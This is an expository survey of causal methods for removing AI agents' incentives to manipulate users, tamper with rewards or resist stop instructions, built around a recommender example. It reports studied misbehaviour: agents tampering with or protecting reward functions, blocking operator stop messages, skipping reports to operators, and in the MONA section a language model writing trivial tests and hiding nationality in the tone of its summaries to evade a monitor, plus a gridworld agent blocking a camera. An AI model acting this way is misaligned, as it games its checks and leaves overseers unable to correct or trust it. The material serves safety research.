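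Removing the agent's reason to influence a delicate variable is safe only if the variable is also stable, meaning that an agent with no such reason is unlikely to harm it by accident. Farquhar and colleagues compare a stable variable to a puzzle box, which opens easily under pressure in the right places but stays shut if someone uses it as a mallet. Similarly, software that makes people type out a command before deleting their files prevents accidental deletion but doesn't stop anyone who wants to delete them.

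They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already think for themselves while many others try to persuade them. This is a hypothesis. They know of no way to prove that a variable is stable, only to show that it isn't by finding ordinary behaviour that harms it.

### Scoring actions with the path cut

Let $Z$ be the delicate variable and $\bar{a}$ a default action that the designer trusts. The path-specific objective scores an action $a$ by

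$$\mathbb{E}[U_{a,\,Z_{\bar{a}}}],$$

which is the expected utility of taking $a$ while $Z$ has the value it would have had under $\bar{a}$. (The full definition also subtracts the utility of the default action, but this is the same for every $a$ and doesn't affect the choice.)

Suppose the recommender's default is to show plain posts. Plain posts then score their usual 4.5 clicks. Heated posts score 3.5, the number of clicks they would get if users' moods were the same as after plain posts, so the recommender shows plain posts.

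| | Plain posts | Heated posts | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agitation adds clicks, ordinary objective | 4.5 | 6 | Heated |
| Agitation adds clicks, path-specific objective | 4.5 | 3.5 | Plain |
| Agitation has no effect on clicks, ordinary objective | 4 | 6 | Heated |
| Agitation has no effect on clicks, path-specific objective | 4 | 6 | Heated |

In the variant where agitation doesn't affect clicks, there is no path to cut. The recommender still shows heated posts and still agitates six users in ten. Agitation is not stable in this variant, because choosing posts only for clicks agitates users as a side effect.

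Cutting the path may also leave the recommender's choice unchanged when agitation does add clicks. If heated posts bring 5 clicks of their own instead of 3, they score 5.5 with the path cut, still more than the 4.5 for plain posts. With two actions and plain posts as the default, the recommender switches only if heated posts wouldn't outscore plain posts without the agitation they cause. Carey's subtractive intent test checks this condition.

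In the original case the default hardly matters, because agitation adds the same number of clicks to both kinds of post. It matters when agitation affects the two kinds differently. Suppose agitation adds 5 clicks to heated posts only. Plain posts score 4 under either default. Heated posts score 3.5 when plain posts are the default but 6 when heated posts are, so with heated posts as the default, the recommender goes on agitating people.

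The objective removes the arrows into the delicate variable but keeps the arrows out of it, so an agent can still respond to the variable's actual value. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent going to get an ice cream. The long way is worth 1, because the ice cream melts. The short way is worth 10, but a person is standing on the path, and the agent would have to push them into the river. An ordinary agent does so. An agent that plans as if the person will stay where they are takes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, this agent takes the short way, because the path is now clear.

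In this example, a penalty of 11 for pushing would work just as well. The path-specific objective is meant for cases where nobody can say what the penalty should be.

### An experiment with drifting preferences

Farquhar and colleagues tested their method in a simulation of content recommendation built by David Krueger and colleagues. It has ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, small neural networks choose articles for a sample of users and receive a reward of 1 for each click. Users who click become more likely to return, and all users become slightly more interested in what they have just seen. The networks learn from each step's clicks, and every ten steps the best performers replace the worst. This selection favours recommenders whose users have become loyal and predictable.

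The researchers treated users' preferences as delicate but allowed the recommenders to build loyalty. They changed only the score used for selection, calculating it with preferences that the recommender had not influenced. They obtained these preferences in three ways:

- They kept the preferences that users had at the start.
- They assumed that each user's favourite type of article becomes slightly more popular with that user at every step.
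- They simulated how preferences would have changed under a recommender that picks articles at random.

Each run lasted 2,000 steps, and the results cover 100 random seeds. All three versions slowed preference drift by similar amounts, though the simulated random recommender did slightly better than the others. Accuracy did not fall meaningfully, loyalty changed about as much as before, and training took less than 15 per cent longer.

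Preferences still drifted. In this simulation people come to like what they see, so an accurate recommender that keeps showing them the same topic changes their tastes even if it has no incentive to do so. Even random recommendations caused some drift. An earlier method, which moves recommenders between groups of users at every step, looked better at first but ended with more drift because it also made the recommendations more accurate.

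Farquhar and colleagues point out that real recommenders could have a worse form of this problem if the content a user already finds most interesting also radicalises her.

### What experiments can't measure

To use a path-specific objective, the designer has to work out how an action would perform if one of its effects were missing. This is feasible for a single step if no unmodelled factor affects both mood and clicks. The designer can measure the moods that plain posts produce, measure how many clicks heated posts get from users in each mood, and combine the two.

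Over several steps, even that assumption may not be enough. Chen Avin, Ilya Shpitser and Judea Pearl showed in 2005 that the problem arises when a variable lies on both a path the objective keeps and a path it cuts, because the variable then has to take two values at once.

Suppose posts affect how long a user's visit lasts, and long visits agitate users while short ones don't. A plain post gets 10 clicks from a user who is agitated and on a long visit, and none otherwise. A heated post gets 2 more clicks in either case. Half of users make long visits after plain posts, and half do after heated posts. Plain posts therefore average 5 clicks per user, and heated posts average 7.

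The designer wants to ignore agitation but count the clicks that longer visits bring. Scoring heated posts this way means combining the visit they would produce with the mood that would have resulted from the visit after plain posts. If the same users make long visits after either kind of post, heated posts score 5 + 2 = 7 and the recommender should show them. If the users who make long visits after heated posts are exactly those who would make short ones after plain posts, nobody has both the long visit and the agitation. Heated posts then score only 2, and the recommender should show plain posts, which score 5. No experiment can distinguish these two possibilities, because each user's first visit can follow only one kind of post.

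A simulator avoids this problem because it can rerun the same user with the same random factors. When no simulator is available, Farquhar and colleagues suggest approximations such as holding the variable at its present value. A poor approximation may lead the agent to choose badly, but it still removes the incentive to control the variable, as long as the substituted value doesn't depend on the agent's action.

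### Inferring preferences from choices

Preferences raise a further difficulty because nobody can observe them directly. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, get round this by assuming that the designer knows how people choose, given what they prefer. In their model, the probability that a user picks an item is proportional to

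$$\Pr(\text{item is offered}) \times e^{\beta v},$$

where $v$ is the item's value to the user and $\beta$ is how consistently she picks what she values. If she sees equal numbers of sport and news posts and picks sport twice as often, then with a $\beta$ of 1, sport must be worth ln 2, or about 0.69, more to her than news. With a $\beta$ of 2, the same choices would imply a difference of only 0.35.

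Given this assumption, a neural network can learn from past interactions how preferences change, and predict how they would change under an undeployed recommender. As a default, Carroll and colleagues use the preferences that people would develop under random recommendations, which they call natural preference shifts.

The experiments tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences could be checked. The network learned from 7,500 sequences of ten interactions each. Users with certain preferences chose more predictably, so a recommender could gain by moving users towards those preferences. The table shows how much users valued the recommended items, judged by the preferences they ended up with, by those they started with and by those they would have developed under random recommendations. The recommenders in the table trained directly on the simulated users.

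| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Maximises long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Maximises the sum of all three measures over the long term | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender that maximised long-term engagement made people like what it showed them, but with their original preferences they would have got nothing from it. The last recommender did best on the other two measures, as expected, because it was trained on them. Its objective still includes the engagement of users whose preferences the recommender has changed, so it isn't purely path-specific.

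Carroll and colleagues also trained and evaluated recommenders using only the learned model of users. On the sum of the three measures, the model gave the ordinary long-term recommender 7.17, when its true score was 3.36, and the penalised one 15.15, when its true score was 15.52. It ranked them correctly but greatly overrated the harmful one. The predictions remained fairly accurate when the researchers gave the model a somewhat wrong account of how people choose. Real users are more complicated, and data from them would have to cover many different recommenders to make predictions about a new one trustworthy.

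### Tampering with the reward

The process that measures success can itself be a delicate variable. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) distinguish two ways an agent can corrupt it. The agent can change the reward function, the program that turns information about the world into a reward, or change the information the program receives.

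Suppose a recommender could edit its own reward function so that each click counts ten times. Heated posts would then earn 60 instead of 6, so a recommender that maximises its future reward has a reason to make the edit. Current-reward-function optimisation removes this reason. The agent predicts the outcome of each plan and scores it with its current reward function. The edit brings no extra clicks, so it doesn't raise the score.

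This still leaves the recommender a reason to prevent changes to its reward function. Suppose the designers plan to deduct ten clicks per agitated user, starting tomorrow. Tomorrow's recommender would then show plain posts, which get 4.5 clicks instead of 6. Today's reward function would score that result 1.5 clicks lower, so today's recommender would gain by blocking the change. The causal path runs from today's action through tomorrow's reward function and tomorrow's choice to tomorrow's clicks.

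The remedy is to cut that path too, by having the agent plan as if its present function would also govern its later choices, even though it won't. In its calculations, tomorrow's posts then get 6 clicks whether or not the change goes through, so the agent gains nothing by blocking it.

Everitt and colleagues work out how optimal agents of each kind would behave in a gridworld with rocks and diamonds. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The reward function is corrected if the agent passes the user, and the agent can also alter it by stepping on certain squares.

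| Agent | What it does |
|---|---|
| Maximises future reward | Alters the function to reward both, and collects both |
| Uses the current function and plans for changes to it | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Uses the current function and ignores changes to it | Doesn't avoid the user, and collects diamonds once corrected |
| Uses the function that would have resulted from a safe policy | Predicts the correction, and collects diamonds |

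The agent that ignores changes has no reason to influence its reward function if the function affects the world only through the agent's actions and the reward depends on the state of the world, not on later versions of the function. The first condition fails if, for example, people inspect the function to decide whether to cooperate with the agent. Such an agent also won't protect the function from accidents. Everitt and colleagues think that whether to use such an agent depends on whether it matters more to guard the function or to let the user change it.

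The last agent in the table can prepare for corrections without resisting them. Its reward function is the one it would have had if it had followed a fixed policy, such as going to the user and staying there. But it may disregard a real correction that the user would not have made under that policy. It also has a reason to find out what that reward function would have been, and Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent learning what people want might interrogate them forcefully.

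None of this prevents an agent from feeding false information to a reward function it hasn't tampered with. In another version of the gridworld, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its own camera, and the current reward function counts them as real diamonds. In 2012, Bill Hibbard proposed one solution, applying the reward function to the agent's beliefs about the world. An agent that has taped up the pictures knows they aren't diamonds, so the function doesn't count them.

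The reward function then has to decode those beliefs correctly. An agent might at first represent 90 per cent confidence in one state as (0.9, 0.1) and, after further training, represent the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). An unchanged reward function would then reward the opposite behaviour. The agent must also be able to observe whether it has made progress, or its beliefs won't contain that information.

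These designs remove reasons to tamper, but an agent that never tampers can still exploit a badly chosen reward. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested language-model agents in text versions of standard safety gridworlds. Optimising the visible reward reliably raised it, but performance on a hidden measure of safety did not improve and sometimes got worse.

### Stop instructions

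Similarly, a designer wants an agent to obey an operator's instruction to stop but not to influence whether the instruction comes. Carey compares two methods that make an agent indifferent to whether it comes.

Suppose a recommender gets 4 clicks on a normal day and none on the one day in ten when its operator tells it to pause. It obeys the operator's messages when it receives them, but it can block them, which reduces its clicks by 0.1 a day. It averages 3.9 clicks a day if it blocks the messages and 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 if it doesn't, so a recommender that maximizes expected clicks will block them.

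Utility indifference adds compensation to the agent's utility whenever it receives a stop instruction, so that it expects the same total with or without the instruction. The recommender then expects 4 if it leaves the messages alone and 3.9 if it blocks them. In effect, it plans as if the instruction will never come, so it has no reason to stay able to obey. It would remove its pause function to save 0.1 clicks, because the compensation also offsets any penalty for failing to stop.

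Causal indifference corrects this by making the agent prepare for both cases. Let $H$ be 1 if the operator lets the agent continue and 0 if the operator tells it to stop. The agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[R_N \mid do(H=1)] + \mathbb{E}[R_S \mid do(H=0)],$$

where $R_N$ is its normal reward and $R_S$ penalises it for failing to stop. Both interventions set $H$ from outside, so the objective ignores any influence the agent has on the instruction. With a penalty of 1 for failing to stop, removing the pause function is worth 4.1 − 1 = 3.1 and keeping it is worth 4. The recommender keeps it, and still has no reason to block messages.

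Neither method gives the agent a reason to keep its operator informed. Suppose the operator learns of faults only from a daily report, and sending it reduces the recommender's clicks by 0.1. Either objective scores sending the report at 3.9 and skipping it at 4. The recommender therefore skips the report, and the operator never learns of faults that would be a reason to stop the recommender.

Carey and Everitt define three conditions that together guarantee that the human is no worse off, on average, than with no agent. The agent must obey stop instructions. It must ensure that the human is vigilant, meaning that the human asks it to stop whenever stopping would be better than continuing. It must also be cautious, meaning that stopping it never leaves the human worse off, on average, than having no agent. Without caution, an agent could make itself so indispensable that even a vigilant human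 would not switch it off.

To prove that the indifference methods meet these conditions, they have to assume caution, and also that an agent with no interest in the instruction will leave the human vigilant. The second assumption plays the same role as stability. Carey and Everitt propose imposing all three conditions directly, but checking vigilance and caution requires knowing what the human values, and a designer who knew that could have the agent maximise it instead.

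### Cutting off later rewards

*MONA* trains an agent by rewarding each action only for its immediate result and an overseer's approval. This removes every path from an action through later states to later rewards. The foresight has to come from the overseer, so the agent learns long plans only if the overseer can see the point of each step.

Researchers at Google DeepMind compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, giving both methods the same rewards. In one, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. The tests were rewarded for being correct, but not for covering the problem. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but trivial tests, which made the code easy to write. With MONA, the model earned less reward, but its code did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

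In another environment, the model first rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from its own summary. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model trained in the ordinary way avoided almost all penalties but still scored higher than it could have without using nationality, because it had learned to hide the information in the tone of its summaries. It described the same small surplus of income over expenses as a favourable point for a Welsh applicant and a cause for concern for an English one. When the researchers swapped the nationalities and kept the correct answers the same, this model's performance fell sharply, while that of the model trained with MONA didn't change.

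The third environment was a gridworld in which a camera ends the episode when it detects a box entering a hole. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both boxes into the hole. Agents trained with MONA pushed in only one box, as intended.

The result depends on where the approval comes from. When the researchers based approval in the loan environment on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model made from each summary, the hidden messages returned, because the summaries could influence the copy. Approval that depends on what actually happens restores the causal path that the method is meant to cut. In the extreme case, an overseer waits for the final outcome and passes the whole reward back to each step, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

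In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) examined what happens when the overseer is a learned model. The baseline came from data that Google DeepMind released for a neural-network version of the camera environment. After ordinary training, the agent cheated 91.5 per cent of the time and behaved as intended 7.7 per cent of the time. After MONA with perfect approval, it never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9 per cent of the time. Heath replaced the perfect approval with classifiers that estimated whether an action would lead to intended behaviour or to cheating. In the best of these runs, the agent never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time.

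That is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to cheat. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and mostly used a single random seed. Longer training might produce a competent agent or bring the cheating back.

The method also has limits that better approval wouldn't remove. It doesn't prevent undesired actions that are rewarded within a single step. The original recommender would still promote heated posts, for example, because they agitate people and get the extra clicks immediately. In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, the recommender that maximised immediate engagement also shifted people's preferences, though less than the long-term one. An agent trained this way also won't learn excellent plans that its overseer can't understand, such as the move in AlphaGo's 2016 match against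 Lee Sedol that experts at first took for a blunder. The researchers developed the method for systems whose misbehaviour people could no longer detect. In 2025 they advised against using it for the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring instead.

### When to cut a path and when to penalise a change

Carey bases the choice between the two repairs on the designer's concern. A designer worried that the agent will manipulate people should cut the path, while a penalty is more suitable for preventing any departure from a baseline, whatever the cause.

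The table shows the difference for the recommender, assuming that plain posts are both the default action and the baseline, and that the penalty has a weight of 5.

| Situation | With the path cut | With a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Agitation adds clicks | Shows plain posts | Shows plain posts |
| Agitation has no effect on clicks | Shows heated posts | Shows plain posts |
| Activists' posts agitate users, and filtering them out costs half a click | Leaves them in | Filters them out |

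Cutting the path doesn't require the designer to choose a weight. In the original case, plain posts score one click higher than heated ones whatever mood the designer substitutes, while a penalty works only if its weight is above 3. But a penalty is easier to base on evidence, since it can use the overall share of agitated users instead of comparing each user's mood in two worlds.

A designer can also combine the two approaches by cutting the path from agitation to clicks and adding a penalty for agitation. The recommender then gains nothing from clicks caused by agitation, and a large enough penalty also keeps it from agitating users as a side effect. But the penalty again gives the recommender an incentive to control users' moods.

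## Which changes in the environment the agent adapts to

A designer can leave an agent to deal with part of the environment only if the agent's policy would change when that part works differently. Suppose users get used to heated posts, which now agitate 20 per cent of them instead of 60. Heated posts then get 3 + 5 × 0.2 = 4 clicks, fewer than the 4.5 for plain posts, so a recommender that retrains on new data switches to plain posts. Suppose instead that agitated users start quarrelling with their families, which doubles the designer's loss from each of them. Clicks don't change, so the recommender keeps recommending heated posts.

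The diagrams used so far only have nodes for what happens. A mechanised causal graph adds nodes for the rules that determine what happens, so that one can ask which of these rules the agent's policy depends on.

### A mouse on ice

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) explains these graphs with a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, and with probability 0.25 the mouse slips and ends up on the side it didn't choose. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 if it chooses right, and with probability 0.3 if it chooses left.

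In the ordinary graph, the mouse's choice affects its position, which affects its utility. The mechanised graph adds a node for each variable's mechanism, which determines how the variable depends on its parents. The mechanism for position is the slipperiness of the ice, the mechanism for utility is where the cheese tends to be, and the mechanism for the choice is the mouse's decision rule.

If the cheese were on the left nine times in ten, going right would succeed only 30 per cent of the time, and a mouse that knew this would go left. It would also go left if, instead, the ice made it slip three times in four. Arrows therefore run from both mechanisms to the decision rule.

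The mouse can adapt to a change only if it has a chance to learn of it. If an experimenter runs many trials with the cheese mostly on the left, she has changed a mechanism, and the mouse can adapt. If she moves the cheese once, after the mouse has formed a habit of going right, she has changed only the value of a variable, and the mouse still goes right.

Kenton and colleagues define an agent by this kind of adaptation. Roughly, an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A firm is an agent because it would set another price if its customers became more sensitive to prices. A rock that is just the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. Under an earlier definition, by Laurent Orseau and colleagues, a system is an agent if an objective provides a short description of its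 behaviour. Kenton and colleagues object that this definition depends only on what the system actually does, so the rock can wrongly qualify as an agent.

A thermostat is a borderline case of an agent. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the installed thermostat would still turn the cooler on in cold weather. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Likewise, most reinforcement learning systems adapt during training but not afterwards, when their policies are frozen. A recommender frozen before users got used to heated posts would keep showing them and get 4 clicks instead of 4.5. Its designer would have to retrain it to correct this.

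### Mechanisms that matter to the best policy

A graphical test, which Kenton and colleagues adapt from Koller and Milch, shows whether the best policy can depend on how a variable $V$ works. One gives $V$ an extra parent, $\hat{V}$, and checks whether the action and the agent's observations d-separate it from the utilities downstream of the action. The best policy can depend on the mechanism of $V$ if they do not:

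$$\hat{V} \not\perp U^D \mid Pa^D \cup \{D\}.$$

If they do, changing how $V$ works doesn't change the probabilities of those utilities once the action and observations are fixed, so the same actions remain best. The table shows the test applied to the two recommenders.

| What changes | Agitation adds clicks | Agitation has no effect on clicks |
|---|---|---|
| How many clicks each kind of post brings | Can change the best policy | Can change the best policy |
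| How posts affect users' moods | Can change the best policy | Can't change the best policy |
| How much the designer minds agitation | Can't change the best policy | Can't change the best policy |

If agitation is a side effect, the recommender would have no reason to stop showing heated posts even if they started agitating every user.

An agent may also respond to a variable without having to adapt to changes in how that variable is determined. The grade predictor that is given an applicant's high school responds to race, because race influences which school a student attends. Suppose the share of the first group that attends school A falls from three quarters to a half. The best predictions are still 80 for school A and 60 for school B, since the school determines the grade. But if teaching at school A gets worse and its students earn 70, the predictor has to change its prediction for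 them. A predictor that isn't given the school has to adapt to the enrolment change too, by lowering its single prediction for everyone from 70 to 67.5.

Designers can sometimes use an agent's adaptation. Kenton and colleagues consider an agent whose actions a human can override, and find that its decision rule depends on how the human does so. Suppose moderators remove a share $r$ of the recommender's heated posts, and a removed post gets no clicks. Heated posts then get 6(1 − r) clicks on average, so the recommender gets more clicks with plain posts once $r$ exceeds a quarter. The moderators can therefore shift it to plain posts without removing every heated one, provided it learns from data that reflects the removals.

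### Finding decisions and utilities by experiment

The test assumes that the decisions and utilities are already marked in the graph. Kenton and colleagues also give a procedure for finding these nodes by experiment.

1. For each pair of nodes, including mechanisms, hold all other nodes fixed and vary the first. If the distribution of the second changes, draw an arrow from the first to the second.
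2. Examine each arrow from the mechanism of one variable, $W$, to the mechanism of another, $V$. Mark it as a terminal link if $V$'s mechanism still responds when $W$ has no effect on anything downstream, but stops responding when $V$ has no effect on anything downstream.
3. Label a variable as a decision if a terminal link leads into its mechanism, and as a utility if one leads out of it. Decisions and utilities that terminal links connect belong to the same agent.

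The first condition for a terminal link picks out what the agent values for its own sake, and the second picks out behaviour that adapts because of its consequences. For the mouse, the link from the cheese's location to the decision rule is terminal, because nothing is downstream of getting the cheese and the mouse would ignore the cheese's location if its choice didn't affect its position. The link from the ice is not terminal, because the mouse would ignore the ice if its position didn't affect whether it got the cheese. The procedure correctly identifies the position as a means and the cheese as the goal.

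Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct graph under several assumptions. Agents must respond optimally to every change and break ties in a fixed way. The experimenter must be able to make each variable depend on its parents in any way she likes, and the agents must find out when she does. Terminal links may lead only into the mechanisms of decisions. Each agent's decisions and utilities must form a connected group. These conditions are much easier to meet in a simulation than in the real world. Under weaker assumptions, the procedure still finds decisions but may also mislabel other variables as decisions.

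The labels also depend on which variables the experimenter records, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge in an online summary, also called *Discovering Agents*. For example, someone who recorded posts and agitation but not clicks would find that the recommender adapts to how posts affect agitation. Because no recorded variable is downstream of agitation, the procedure would label agitation as the recommender's utility.

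In a comment on the summary, a reader objects that there is no clear boundary between ordinary variables and mechanisms. Kenton and colleagues treat mechanisms as fixed within a single episode, but the reader points out that people and other reflective agents can change their policy after one event. Suppose a recommender reads a notice that users have got used to heated posts and immediately switches to plain ones. A modeller could treat this as a new policy, or as a fixed policy with the notice as one of its observations. In the second case, a system with frozen parameters can appear to adapt without changing its policy, so whether the same behaviour counts as an agent's depends on the modeller's choice.

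The distinction is still useful because it can reveal a dependence that an ordinary graph doesn't show. Everitt and colleagues proposed rewarding a recommender for the clicks that a model predicts from a user's original opinions, instead of for actual clicks. In their graph, no path runs from the posts through the user's changed opinions to utility, so the recommender has no instrumental control incentive on those opinions. But engineers often fit such a model to past clicks. If heated posts have been getting 6 clicks because they agitate people, the model will predict about 6 clicks for them, and the recommender will show them. If heated posts no longer agitated more people than plain posts do, the next version of the model would predict 3.5 clicks for them, and the recommender would switch to plain posts.

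The recommender therefore adapts to how posts affect moods, although its utility no longer depends on any particular user's mood. In the mechanised graph, an arrow runs from the mechanism for moods to the mechanism for utility, and another runs from the mechanism for utility to the policy. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the ordinary incentive tests are reliable only if no arrow leads into the mechanism of a non-decision variable. They think Everitt and colleagues probably had in mind a method of predicting clicks that meets this condition, but the original graph doesn't show which method the designers would use.

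### What a robust agent must know

An agent that adapts well to many changes must have information about how its environment works. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) makes this precise for changes called local interventions. A local intervention changes a variable's values by a fixed rule that ignores all other variables. For example, it might turn every sport fan into a news fan. A mixture of local interventions applies each one with some probability. An agent's regret is how far its expected utility falls short of the best possible.

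Suppose an agent has low regret after every mixture of local interventions on its environment. Richens and Everitt prove that its policies then determine an approximate causal model of all the variables upstream of its utility, including their arrows and probabilities. The model is exact if the regret is zero. For small regret, the maximum error grows in proportion to the regret, and the model may miss some weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

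The proof recovers the model by finding the point at which the agent's decision changes. For example, suppose the recommender gets 4 clicks for a post that matches a user's taste and 1 for a post that doesn't. It can't see tastes, but it is told how its population of users has changed. The probabilities below come from a worked example in Ceriscioli and Mohan's *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*.

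Suppose 70 per cent of people prefer sport if they live on the coast, but only 10 per cent do if they live inland. An observer who doesn't know this tells the recommender that all its users now live on the coast, and it shows sport. She then describes populations in which only a share $q$ of users are ordinary coastal people and the rest are news fans. Sport fans make up $0.7q$ of such a population, so the recommender switches to news when $q$ falls below 5/7, the point at which $0.7q$ is a half. She can then divide a half by the switching point to find the share of sport fans on the coast, 0.5 ÷ (5/7) = 0.7.

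She repeats the procedure with people who live inland, adding sport fans until the recommender switches from news to sport. This happens when q = 5/9, so news fans make up 0.5 ÷ 5/9 = 0.9 of the inland population. The two populations have different tastes, so she also learns that where people live influences what they like.

If the recommender may fall short of the best result by up to 0.3 clicks per user, it might switch anywhere between q = 0.64 and q = 0.79. The observer could then infer only that between 64 and 78 per cent of coastal people prefer sport. If the recommender falls short by at most 0.03 clicks, the range narrows to 69–71 per cent.

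The agent has "learned" a causal model in the sense that any fact about the environment that could be worked out from the model could also be worked out from how the agent would act after each change. The agent need not store the model in a recognisable form or reason with it step by step.

The theorem has several conditions:

- The action must not affect utility through any other variable. Formally, no variable is both downstream of the action and upstream of utility: $Desc_D \cap Anc_U = \emptyset$.
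- No single policy is best for every possible distribution of the environment's variables.
- These variables include all common causes, though the agent need not observe them.
- The agent copes with changes to all of these variables, including the ones it can't observe.
- The numbers in the model are not an exceptional case. For example, if a variable changes only how much clicks vary and never their average, the best policy doesn't reveal it.

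Coping with every change is a demanding requirement. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. To make good decisions there without retraining, the doctor must know how the treatment, diseases and symptoms are related. A doctor who has only worked on one ward might do well by following correlations that would fail elsewhere. Richens and Everitt expect agents that cope with fewer kinds of change to have some causal knowledge, but less than a full model.

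The theorem covers only variables upstream of utility, so it doesn't imply that the agent has information about its side effects. Suppose sport posts agitate 60 per cent of users in one world and nobody in another, the worlds are otherwise the same, and agitation has no effect on clicks. Whatever happens to people's tastes or where they live, the same posts are best in both worlds. A recommender can therefore have zero regret in both without any information about which one it is in. It may have this information anyway, for example because it is a language model trained on text about online arguments, but its success at getting clicks is no evidence that it does.

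### When actions change the environment

The first condition excludes most of the cases that worry designers. The original recommender gets clicks by agitating people, so its action affects their agitation, which in turn affects its utility. In most reinforcement learning, actions likewise change the state of the environment, which determines the reward. Richens and Everitt expected their theorem to extend to such cases, because the condition serves mainly to simplify the proofs.

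Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) prove in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* that adaptable agents must have learned a causal model in these cases too. Their earlier workshop paper, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents*, gives an algorithm for recovering the model from the agent's policies. Its example is a smart sprinkler that is given the month but not whether it will rain. Rain and the sprinkler both wet the grass, and the sprinkler gains utility when the grass is wet but loses some when it uses water.

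The workshop version replaces the condition on actions with other assumptions. The agent must be exactly optimal after every change. The observer must know the utility function, which variables the action directly affects, and how those variables depend on their parents. In the sprinkler example, the observer must already know how watering and rain affect the grass, and the algorithm recovers how the chance of rain depends on the month.

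The original recommender shows why some assumption of this kind is necessary. Heated posts bring one click fewer than plain posts but gain five for each additional agitated user. If $p_H$ and $p_P$ are the probabilities of agitation after heated and plain posts, heated posts are better by

$$5(p_H - p_P) - 1$$

clicks. Local interventions on agitation can shrink, remove or reverse the difference between the two probabilities, but the best post always depends on this difference alone. An observer can work out from the recommender's choices that heated posts raise the probability of agitation by 0.5. She can't tell whether they raise it from 0.1 to 0.6 or from 0.4 to 0.9. The recommender can be perfectly robust to these changes without knowing how many of its users are agitated.

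The theorem still excludes variables that are not upstream of utility. Ceriscioli and Mohan assume there are none, and explain that their algorithm would ignore any that existed and "not recover" how they work. Extended to actions that change the environment, the theorem therefore covers a means such as agitation when it affects clicks, but not side effects.

They also show how to learn enough about an environment from one adaptable agent to work out the best policies for other agents in it. This could help a designer whose own objective depends on the same variables as the agent's. But if the designer also values something outside the agent's part of the graph, someone has to investigate that separately. Ceriscioli (2026), in *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents*, proposes studying what agents believe about parts of the environment that are only partly relevant to their task, including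 which parts they consider safe to manipulate in pursuit of their goals.

### Agents that can pursue many goals

An agent with a single objective can ignore whatever doesn't affect that objective, but an agent that can pursue many goals needs to know more. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) study agents that choose actions to achieve a given goal. A goal may be to reach a certain state or to complete a sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals, and it may offer a choice between several such sequences. The agent's failure rate is at most $\delta$, meaning its probability of success is at least $1 - \delta$ times that of the best possible agent.

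They assume that the agent fully observes its environment, that the environment's rules don't change, and that every state is reachable from every other. Let $P$ be the true probability that a given action leads from one state to another, and let $\hat{P}$ be an estimate worked out from the agent's choices alone. They prove that, for $n$ greater than 1,

$$|\hat{P} - P| \leq \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

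The method gives the agent a choice between two goals that it can't achieve together, and its first action shows which one it thinks it is more likely to achieve. For example, one goal might require an action to have a certain result at most three times in ten attempts, and the other might require more than three. Varying this threshold shows roughly how likely the agent thinks the result is.

If $P$ is 0.5 and the failure rate is 10 per cent, the error in the estimate is at most 0.11 for an agent that can handle sequences of 51 sub-goals, and at most 0.03 for one that can handle 501. The error can be larger relative to the probability when events are rare. If $P$ is 0.01, the limit for 51 sub-goals is 0.02, twice the probability, so a fairly capable agent can still have learned little about unlikely accidents. In experiments, the estimates became more accurate as agents learned to achieve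 longer goals, even when the agents broke the assumption about failure rates.

The result covers every transition between states, because the goals can refer to any state. If the state includes users' moods, an agent that can achieve any such goal must know how posts affect moods, even if moods have no effect on clicks. The earlier theorems don't guarantee this knowledge. However, an agent whose assigned goal is to get clicks has no reason to avoid the side effects it knows about. The knowledge helps the designer only if she puts moods into the goal, or extracts what the agent knows and uses it to choose a better objective.

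Agents that pursue only immediate goals don't need a model of the environment's transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues prove that we may learn nothing useful about these probabilities even from an optimal agent of this kind. For example, a recommender that aims to agitate a user with its next post needs to represent only that heated posts are more likely to do so than plain ones, not how likely each is.

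Two later papers extend the result to agents that see only part of their environment: *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) and Goyal and Yadav's *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*. Goyal and Yadav assume that one can repeatedly return the agent to an earlier situation and test it again. The reset need not be exact, because small differences between the situations add only a small error.

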